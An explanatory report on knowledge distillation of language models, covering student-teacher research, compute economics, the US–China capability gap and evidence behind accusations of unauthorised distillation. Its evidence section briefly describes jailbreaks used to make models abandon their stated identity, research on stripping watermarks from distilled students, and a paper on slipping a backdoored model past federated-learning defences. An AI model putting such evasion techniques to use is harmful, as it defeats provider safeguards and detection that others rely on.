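Training on long reasoning traces can harm small students. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. These models learned better from a mix of long and short solutions, or from a mix of solutions from large and small teachers. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on 1,000 to 2,300 maths problems. In 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower after training than before.

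Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the effect of capacity. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured each one's loss at predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. The student's loss $L_S$ followed this law to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}\,(1+r^{1/f})^{cf}}$$

The two quantities $K$ and $r$ are

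$$K = \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{g}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. The term $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

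The law starts from the teacher's loss and adds a penalty for the student's failure to match it. The quantity $K$ shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more data. For a given $K$, the penalty grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. When the teacher is far ahead of the student, $r$ is small, the bracket below the line is close to 1 and the law reduces to

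$$L_S \approx L_T + \frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

With invented values of $c_0 = 2$ and $K = 4$, teachers with losses of 3, 2 and 1.5 produce students with losses of 3.44, 3.00 and 3.28, so the middle teacher produces the best student. If a larger student lowers $K$ to 1, the students' losses become 3.11, 2.25 and 1.94, and the strongest teacher produces the best student.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, and that a student trained on enough ordinary text always catches up with a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient when the student's training budget is limited and somebody has already paid for the teacher, as is the case for a company copying a rival's model. But their scaling law describes pre-training on a teacher's full probabilities, so its constants can't be used to predict the result of fine-tuning on text from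 an API.

### Narrow gains and factual knowledge

A student improves most at the kinds of task in its training data. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested the six R1 students alongside ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. On syllogisms, the R1 students averaged 96% and the ordinary models 84%. On common-sense questions about causes, the averages were 67% and 65%, and three of the six students did worse than their ordinary counterparts. About three quarters of R1's training examples for its students were reasoning problems with checkable answers, which resemble syllogisms more than they resemble common-sense questions.

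Factual knowledge transfers poorly for a related reason. A method such as checking a result by substitution works on thousands of problems, but each fact has to be learned separately, and the student is trained only on those that appear in the teacher's answers. A small model also has less room to store facts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse than the full versions on tasks that rely heavily on recall. It also warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that the apparent savings in computing power from distilling R1 differ greatly between MATH and GPQA. A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a student has its teacher's general ability.

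### Where the student's reasoning comes from

A student that scores well may reason like its teacher or may only have become better at using what it already knew, and the score does not show which. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to distinguish the two sentence by sentence. They gave distilled models new problems, then calculated how probable each sentence of the output was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. If a sentence was much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, they classed it as coming from the teacher. If its probability was similar under those two models but higher under the distilled student, they classed it as "boosted", meaning that distillation had strengthened an existing habit.

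Together, these two classes made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach, and they appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, apparently because distillation strengthened some of the students' bad habits as well as their good ones.

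Teacher-like sentences may be linked to correct answers only because they are more common in answers to easy problems. Liu and colleagues tested this by choosing, for each training question, the answer with the most teacher sentences. Students trained on these answers scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on randomly chosen ones. This is better evidence that the teacher's sentences help, but selecting for the number of sentences also favours longer answers, and their length may account for part of the gain.

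To study the weights directly, Kim and colleagues froze each student's original weights and trained only a small added set, called an adapter, which therefore held everything the student learned. Adapters trained on long reasoning shared several directions of change. Deleting those directions cut phrases such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous frequency and left short, complete solutions. When the researchers added the directions at double strength to a student that had learned to answer briefly, the phrases returned, but the student rarely finished its answer. None of these edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student.

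The smallest students thus picked up the style of long reasoning without its benefits, much as the 2023 imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. This was a hard test for long reasoning, because every training problem also had a correct short solution. The exact location of the behaviour is also uncertain, because deleting random directions of similar strength often worked nearly as well.

Hu and colleagues mainly asked whether students also learn when to think hard. For each problem, they compared the length of a model's reasoning with the time people took to answer. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the distilled students, below the 0.53 for the ordinary instruction-tuned models, which Hu and colleagues call the students' base models. Students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as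 those models. Hu and colleagues describe this as a fixed inflation of length regardless of difficulty, and attribute it to SFT giving filler and crucial steps equal weight.

The comparison has two weaknesses. R1 is far larger than its students and was trained differently, so the study can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of size. Also, the four Qwen students did not start from the instruction-tuned models in the comparison. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists pre-trained Qwen models as their starting points. The lower correlation is therefore not strictly a loss caused by distillation. The students with the lower correlation were also more accurate, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%, so a student can get better at solving problems while dividing its effort among them less sensibly.

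### When a student surpasses its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues expected imitators to be, at most, roughly as capable as the model they copy. That is reasonable for a student that only reproduces its teacher's answers, but a student can surpass its teacher if it gets information from somewhere else.

An answer check is one such source. R1 solved AIME 2024 problems on 79.8% of its attempts, but with 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once. A developer that keeps only the correct attempts can therefore train the student on solutions that the teacher finds only occasionally. Whether the student can use them depends on its capacity, and none of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on the four tests in the table.

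Reinforcement learning after distillation improves the student further, because it rewards correct answers instead of resemblance to the teacher's. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the developer Skywork used it to raise the 32-billion-parameter R1 student's AIME 2024 score from 72.6% to 79.7%, level with R1. A similar effort raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 55.5% to 69.8%. *R^3* (2026) reports a rise from 47.8% to 60.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average on five maths tests. These gains are in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they do not show that the students matched R1 more broadly.

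When Busbridge and colleagues trained large students on the predictions of small teachers, some of the students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula cannot reproduce this result, because it always adds a positive penalty to the teacher's loss. A plausible explanation is that a small teacher's errors are partly random, and a larger student trained on billions of its predictions learns the consistent pattern and averages out much of the noise.

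A student sometimes appears to outperform its teacher only because the test is small. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 97.7% on problems about the order of objects and its teacher, R1, scored 94.2%, a difference of about three questions.

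## How far distillation narrows the gap to the leading models

A student model can come close to its teacher on particular tests, as R1's students did in mathematics. But a company behind the frontier still needs computing power for pre-training, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving its customers, and the leaders have far more of it.

### What distillation saves in computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, asked whether trailing developers could make up a tenfold difference by using their compute more efficiently.

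An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better algorithms helps followers more, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying the leaders' ideas helps, but leaders also read what followers publish. Distillation is more one-sided, since the company with the strongest model has no better one to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If the saving were fivefold, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to a twofold one.

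The guess is based on a few comparisons. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, judging by their speed, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

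This evidence is patchy, as Epoch AI says. One comparison counts compute, another tokens and the third parameters, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. A model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run but not necessarily cheaper to train. OpenAI could also use its own teachers without restriction, whereas a rival gets only text. Epoch AI says in its notes that the R1 students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on text, which makes the R1 example more relevant to a company copying a model through an API.

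A saving on one part of the budget is also smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Suppose a share $f$ of a follower's compute goes on work that distillation makes $s$ times cheaper. The overall saving is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $s = 5$, the overall saving is 3.6-fold if $f$ is 90%, but only 1.3-fold if $f$ is 30%. Nobody outside these companies knows $f$. It could be fairly high, because a developer that can see a rival's answers may need fewer experiments to learn what good training data looks like.

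The difference in compute may now be larger than tenfold. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Epoch AI's example compared different companies, so the two figures do not show a trend. At a 36-fold disadvantage, even a tenfold saving would leave DeepSeek with less than a third of OpenAI's effective compute.

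### What a campaign costs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges through Claude. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At a hypothetical average price of $10 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost $1.5 million to $4 million.

A different calculation gives a higher figure, about $16 million. According to Huxiu, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost an average of $1.01 per task in its tests, and the calculation applies that price to 16 million tasks. The estimate is probably too high, since a single task can involve many exchanges.

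The companies may have paid less than list price. A September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describes developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, said the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The same article describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages.

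The estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens is far more than the roughly 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS puts that fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion and says the extracted text would exceed it by orders of magnitude even if split among the three companies. Using the 4.3 billion figure, an equal split would give each company 12 to 31 times as much as R1's set. In fact, MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens from Claude, less than it used to fine-tune R1. He expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

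The raw total also overstates the amount of training data. When a model works as an agent, its software often resends the earlier conversation with every request, so the same tokens are counted repeatedly. Lambert adds that developers mostly use a strong model to process and refine existing data, generating many tokens to get a few good ones. But the 16 million exchanges are only those Anthropic had detected by February. A later accusation against operators linked to Alibaba brings the total to at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. At Lambert's rate, that would be roughly 450 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens.

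The alternative is to pay experts to write the examples. If each of the 600,000 reasoning examples in R1's set took an expert one hour at $50 an hour, they would cost $30 million. At $10 per million tokens, a model could write the whole 4.3-billion-token set for $43,000, or for under $700,000 if the developer generated 16 answers for every one it kept. The wage and the hour are assumptions, but the difference is so large that other plausible values would not reverse it. American companies buy expert-written data on a large scale from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects), reports that China has no comparable industry, and that one Chinese lab tried local vendors and found the quality poor.

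Distillation also lets a company buy the use of computing power that chip controls make scarce. Lambert points out that Chinese labs have more funding than they can spend on research chips, and that getting around a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. CNAS says that generating data on American servers frees the developers' own chips for other work.

Generating the tokens takes fairly little computing power, though. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token. If the teacher used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating 400 billion tokens would take $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 2% of the $4 \times 10^{24}$ that Epoch AI estimates were used to train R1. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the share of chip time would be higher. Even so, a follower mainly gains the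 skill that the teacher's developer already paid to create.

The best-known figure in the debate is DeepSeek's estimate of about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1. The estimate covers the GPU hours at rental prices, but not earlier research or failed experiments. The three US agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation campaigns to train both V3 and R1, and that doing so reduces the money and time a company spends on training a frontier model. If they are right, the $5.6 million also leaves out work that American companies paid for, and a company without a model to distill from could not expect to match it. But the agencies' account doesn't establish how much more DeepSeek would have spent without distillation.

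### How far behind the followers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single number for each model. It assumes that a model of capability $C$ will score about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $a$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best reproduce all the known scores, which allows it to compare models that took different tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

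By this measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. SCSP, using approximate values read from Epoch AI's chart, found that the gap narrowed from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to 9 points in November 2025.

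In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, released 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3. Trend lines fitted to the best Chinese and US models gave a gap of 6.1 months. SCSP later put K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163.

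These figures measure the time since an American model first reached K3's level. The time until Chinese models reach the current American level has to be forecast, and in this case it is longer. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, has an estimated ECI of 161. If the trends hold, scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch.

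Other measures showed a smaller gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third in the world and was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Scaling01 argues that this index reflects everyday usefulness more than general capability, because agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of it. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7%.

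By December the Artificial Analysis index no longer supported that view. Huxiu reports that on 8 December American companies held all the top ten spots. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with a score of 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex agent tasks. But American companies also released better models. In a little over a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

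Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, about five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. Even if distillation makes a model cheap to develop, running it can still be expensive.

A drop in scores on private questions would be expected if Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests, through distillation or otherwise. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that unauthorised distillation produces models that only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

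### Why convergence does not prove distillation

The gap narrowed over roughly the years in which American companies say the distillation campaigns grew, which suggests that distillation may have contributed. But followers can also catch up without copying any outputs, because knowing that something works, and roughly how, spares them much of the search. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival within seven months, before DeepMind had published its detailed methods. The rival scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Similarly, several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

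Scaling01 noticed that Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising faster than American companies' scores since about August to October 2025, and considered using this to date the start of large-scale distillation. Scaling01 acknowledged that this isn't a particularly good estimate. The calculation used only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Followers may also improve faster because they know which direction to take, and because the index tests well-known skills that suit reinforcement learning. American developers were also holding back some of their strongest models, so the gap between public models could shrink without the followers improving any faster.

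Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS notes that this pattern fits distillation, because coding and science skills may be easier to extract, but it fits equally well with companies focusing on skills that customers pay for.

Release dates can rule out some models as teachers. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Lambert concludes on his Substack, natolambert, that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Copying Fable 5, the model K3 was most often compared with, therefore probably doesn't explain K3's results. K3's developers could still have distilled older versions of Claude.

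By December, American companies had released stronger models and improved their defences, the index had changed, and the US government had tightened access to chips. The wider gap that month therefore does not show that distillation had stopped working.

### How large the contribution is

CNAS argues that the accused companies' behaviour suggests distillation helps them. They are technically skilled, well funded and compete fiercely with each other, so using distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS adds that Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has urged Chinese AI companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts", and that China's weak market for expert data leaves developers with few substitutes for distillation.

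The firms' behaviour is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs. But by the estimates above, it costs a few million dollars, perhaps $16 million at the high end. A company training frontier models could sensibly pay that to get ahead by a few weeks in coding alone, so the firms' willingness to pay sets only a low minimum on the benefit. To show that distillation is a main cause of Chinese progress, CNAS would need evidence of how large the benefit is.

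In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. In the same article, published by AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

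Lambert argues that distillation has a smaller effect, and is becoming less important, because of how developers now train models. Before companies scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers supplied much of the improvement over a base model. Reinforcement learning now supplies a growing part, and it needs the student's own attempts. Even with a good set of distilled answers, a developer still has to spend a long time generating more data, filtering it and training further to produce a model comparable to K3. Lambert still expects distillation to help a good deal when a developer enters a new field, and mentions CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

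The argument shows where most of the improvement happens, but not what would happen without the teacher. Reinforcement learning may produce nearly all the measurable improvement and still have depended on a cold start from a few distilled solutions. R1-Zero needed no cold start in mathematics, but long software projects and research tasks are harder, because a random success is less likely and there may be no reliable answer to check against. The value of a teacher depends on how hard it would be to produce the first successful examples some other way.

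Toner takes a middle position. She thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese developers by letting them speed up or skip certain phases of development, but that several other factors matter at least as much. These include both legitimate factors, such as real innovation by Chinese researchers, and illegitimate ones, such as hacking and leaks by insiders. She notes that an important training method may fit into a sentence or two, so an employee who changes jobs can remember it and take it to a new employer.

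Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* distinguishes a model's total ability from its lead over competitors. Sequoia credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers and strong base models, but thinks distillation shortens the expensive final step from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. Distillation could therefore account for little of a Chinese model's total ability but much of its advantage over American open-weight models. If so, Toner could be right about the causes of Chinese progress overall, and CNAS could be right that distillation affects which labs are close to the frontier. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, does not measure distillation's contribution, and the looser training rules it recommends would benefit American start-ups.

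### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of distillation, a researcher would put a Chinese developer's base model through the same training twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they have neither the base model as it stood before post-training nor the developer's private data, and the distilled answers are spread across the records of several American providers. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars now, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that they will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

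The test would also need a realistic substitute for the distilled data. If the second run only leaves that data out, it will exaggerate the effect, because a real company would spend the money on experts, open-weight teachers or more reinforcement learning. The result might also soon be out of date. CNAS points out that using an American model to grade work of 10,000 tokens may have a very different effect from using it to grade work of 10 million.

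Smaller experiments, such as those with the R1 students and OpenThoughts, can measure the gain for one student, one dataset and one kind of task. The developers could run something closer to the full test, and may already have done so when deciding which data to use, but they have little reason to publish the result.

### What would happen if access ended

The two sides predict different effects from losing access to American models. If distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, the loss should make each new Chinese model slower and more expensive to develop, and the gap should keep widening. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, predicts a temporary setback because it sees distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of data. It expects a market for expert data to appear in China once there is enough demand, since such a market has low barriers to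 entry.

He also predicts that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer more than labs inside large technology groups, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Part of his evidence was that Anthropic had caught only independent labs, but Anthropic later attributed its largest reported campaign, of 28.8 million exchanges, to operators linked to Alibaba. If that attribution is correct, a large group's own data may not fully substitute for a stronger model's answers.

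Lambert wrote in Interconnects that stopping distillation through so many scattered accounts seems almost impossible, and that restricting GPU sales would have far more effect.

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said new US limits on overseas computing could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

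This is more direct than inferring a cause from benchmark scores, because it concerns a particular model that is late. But it is one anonymous account, and safeguards are only part of the reason it gives for the delay, with no estimate of their share. The limits on computing took effect on 19 November, so from then on their effects are hard to separate from those of the safeguards. In the same article, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, but that forecast is about chips alone. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in November, using an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times article is therefore some evidence that losing access slows a follower down, but it is too early to say whether the effect lasts.

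A third possibility is that the leaders themselves slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would remain if American companies deliberately slowed their progress. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If American models stopped improving, followers could keep distilling them for a while but would have less and less to learn, while homegrown progress would continue. The more of China's recent gains came from distillation, the longer an American lead would survive a slowdown.

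### Onward spread through open-weight models

Ending access to American models would not remove what earlier student models have already learned from them. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can use those models as teachers without an account at Anthropic or OpenAI. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed an ability, the others can freely distil it from that company's models.

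Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model that handles text, images and audio, on 15 July 2026. It pre-trained the model itself but began supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital. This was lawful because Moonshot makes K2.5's weights available, whereas using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way would have broken their providers' terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets others use and modify the model commercially, so they can train their own models on Inkling's outputs.

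Sequoia describes the full route as running from American frontier models, through alleged unauthorised distillation, to Chinese open-weight models and then to lawful training in the West. Inkling demonstrates the last step, while the earlier ones are less certain in this case. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but that doesn't show that K2.5's useful answers came from any such distillation, and Moonshot also did a great deal of its own training. Sequoia says that how much of Inkling came from Kimi is not the relevant point.

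Lambert also points out that open-weight models may be easier to learn from, because researchers can run them as they like and adjust them. This would explain why a developer with legal access to several teachers might pick a Chinese one even if that model had never learned anything from Claude. Sequoia slightly overstates its case when it presents the lawful direct route from American models as missing, because OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and Ma and colleagues used it to prepare training data. It is weaker, with an ECI of about 140 compared with 145 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later.

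An open-weight teacher can pass its abilities to many other models. Sequoia cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models (versions that developers trained further) in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Not all of these adaptations are products, and not all of them learned something that originated in an American model. But an ability that enters such a widely used family can reach thousands of other models without anyone contacting the original provider.

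Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average only four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on the ECI. Blocking distillation therefore protects a provider's newest abilities only until open-weight developers reproduce them, by whatever method. After that, the provider's terms no longer control who can distill a model with those abilities.

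## The accusations against Chinese developers and the evidence

American companies and officials have publicly accused six Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The accusations tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people working for the developer collected answers from an American model against its owner's rules. The second is that the developer trained a model on those answers, and the third is that this training made the model noticeably better.

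A provider's records can establish the first claim. The accused company holds most of the evidence for the second. Testing the third properly would require repeating a training run without the distilled data, which no outsider can do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A provider can see which account sent a request, how the account holder paid, the network address the request came from and its content. These details can link scattered accounts to one customer, and sometimes to a particular employee. Resellers make this harder because they may send many customers' requests through the same accounts. The provider also can't see what happens after the answer reaches the customer, so a request for something useful only as training data is good evidence of what the customer intended but doesn't show that any training followed.

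Some distillation may leave no suspicious records, because a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on that model's outputs. A language model doesn't remember its training, so when a user asks who made it, it gives an answer that its training made probable. ChatGPT conversations have filled the web since late 2022, and in recent web pages "I am a language model created by" may be followed by "OpenAI" more often than by any other name. A model trained on those pages will often repeat that name unless post-training teaches it the right one. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini Pro sometimes identified itself as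 Baidu's chatbot when they asked in Chinese, although Google had little reason to copy a weaker model.

Suppose that 90% of models distilled directly from ChatGPT would call themselves ChatGPT under pressure, as would 60% of models that had only encountered ChatGPT conversations in web training data. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing a model do this should raise the probability of direct distillation from 50% to just 60%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

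Sunbowen Lee and colleagues tried to measure such signs in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). Their first test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, to make models contradict their usual account of who they are. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Those two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus ranked at or near the top for suspected distillation.

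The second test used a language model to compare each model's answers with GPT-4o's in style, structure and content. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max resembled GPT-4o more closely than Meta's Llama 3.1 did. Overall, Lee and colleagues found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Doubao's result shows that a Chinese developer can train on the modern web without getting a high score. However, ByteDance may have filtered its data better or trained its model more thoroughly on its own name. Lee and colleagues also found stronger signs of distillation in base models than in finished ones. This fits the web explanation at least as well as distillation through an API, because developers mostly use API answers in post-training, which comes after the base model. The jailbreaks weaken the evidence too,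 because a prompt that pushes a model to abandon its usual identity may also push it to invent one.

Similar answers are just as ambiguous as evidence of distillation. Two chatbots may reply with tidy lists because human raters rewarded both for them, and correct solutions to a maths problem look alike whoever writes them. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, especially odd ones that models unconnected to the teacher do not make.

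Watermarks can provide much stronger evidence. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's text. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split at each step into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student trained on watermarked text learns a weak form of the same preference.

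If a student has never seen the watermark, about half its tokens should be green by chance. When $G$ of $N$ tokens are green, the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{G - N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 4, and chance alone would produce a result that high about once in 30,000 tests. This assumes the tokens are independent, so the tester has to remove repeated phrases first. Sander and colleagues detected the watermark in an open-weight student with more confidence than this even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

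This kind of test provides direct evidence about the second claim, that the developer trained on the teacher's text, and doesn't require access to the developer's data. It doesn't show how the developer got the text, because watermarked answers also end up on the web. A provider could largely settle that question by giving suspect accounts a separate watermark.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to Cheung. This is technically possible. Google researchers published a text watermark in 2024, and Anthropic has since published an explanation of Claude's. If Bessent meant watermarks of this kind, they would be better evidence of training on American models' outputs than anything else in the public accusations. To check his statement, outsiders would need to know which models the government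 tested, which watermark it looked for and how strong the signal was. Cheung writes that the study by Lee and colleagues corroborates Bessent, but a model calling itself Claude is not evidence of a watermark.

The absence of a watermark would not clear a developer either. Cheung describes Chinese military researchers studying how to remove watermarks while keeping what the student has learned. Their work is among dozens of Chinese papers Cheung reviews, some of which openly report distilling American models. Researchers at Xidian University and a police counterterrorism laboratory had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, then corrected the weaker ones by hand. Such papers show that Chinese researchers know and use these methods, but not what DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Some of the evidence is also less relevant than Cheung suggests. Cheung presents *A Knowledge Distillation-Based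 Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* as a way of hiding distillation, but the paper is about getting a tampered model past the defences of a shared training system.

### OpenAI's and Google's accusations

OpenAI made its first accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI did not publish its evidence or say how many exchanges it had found.

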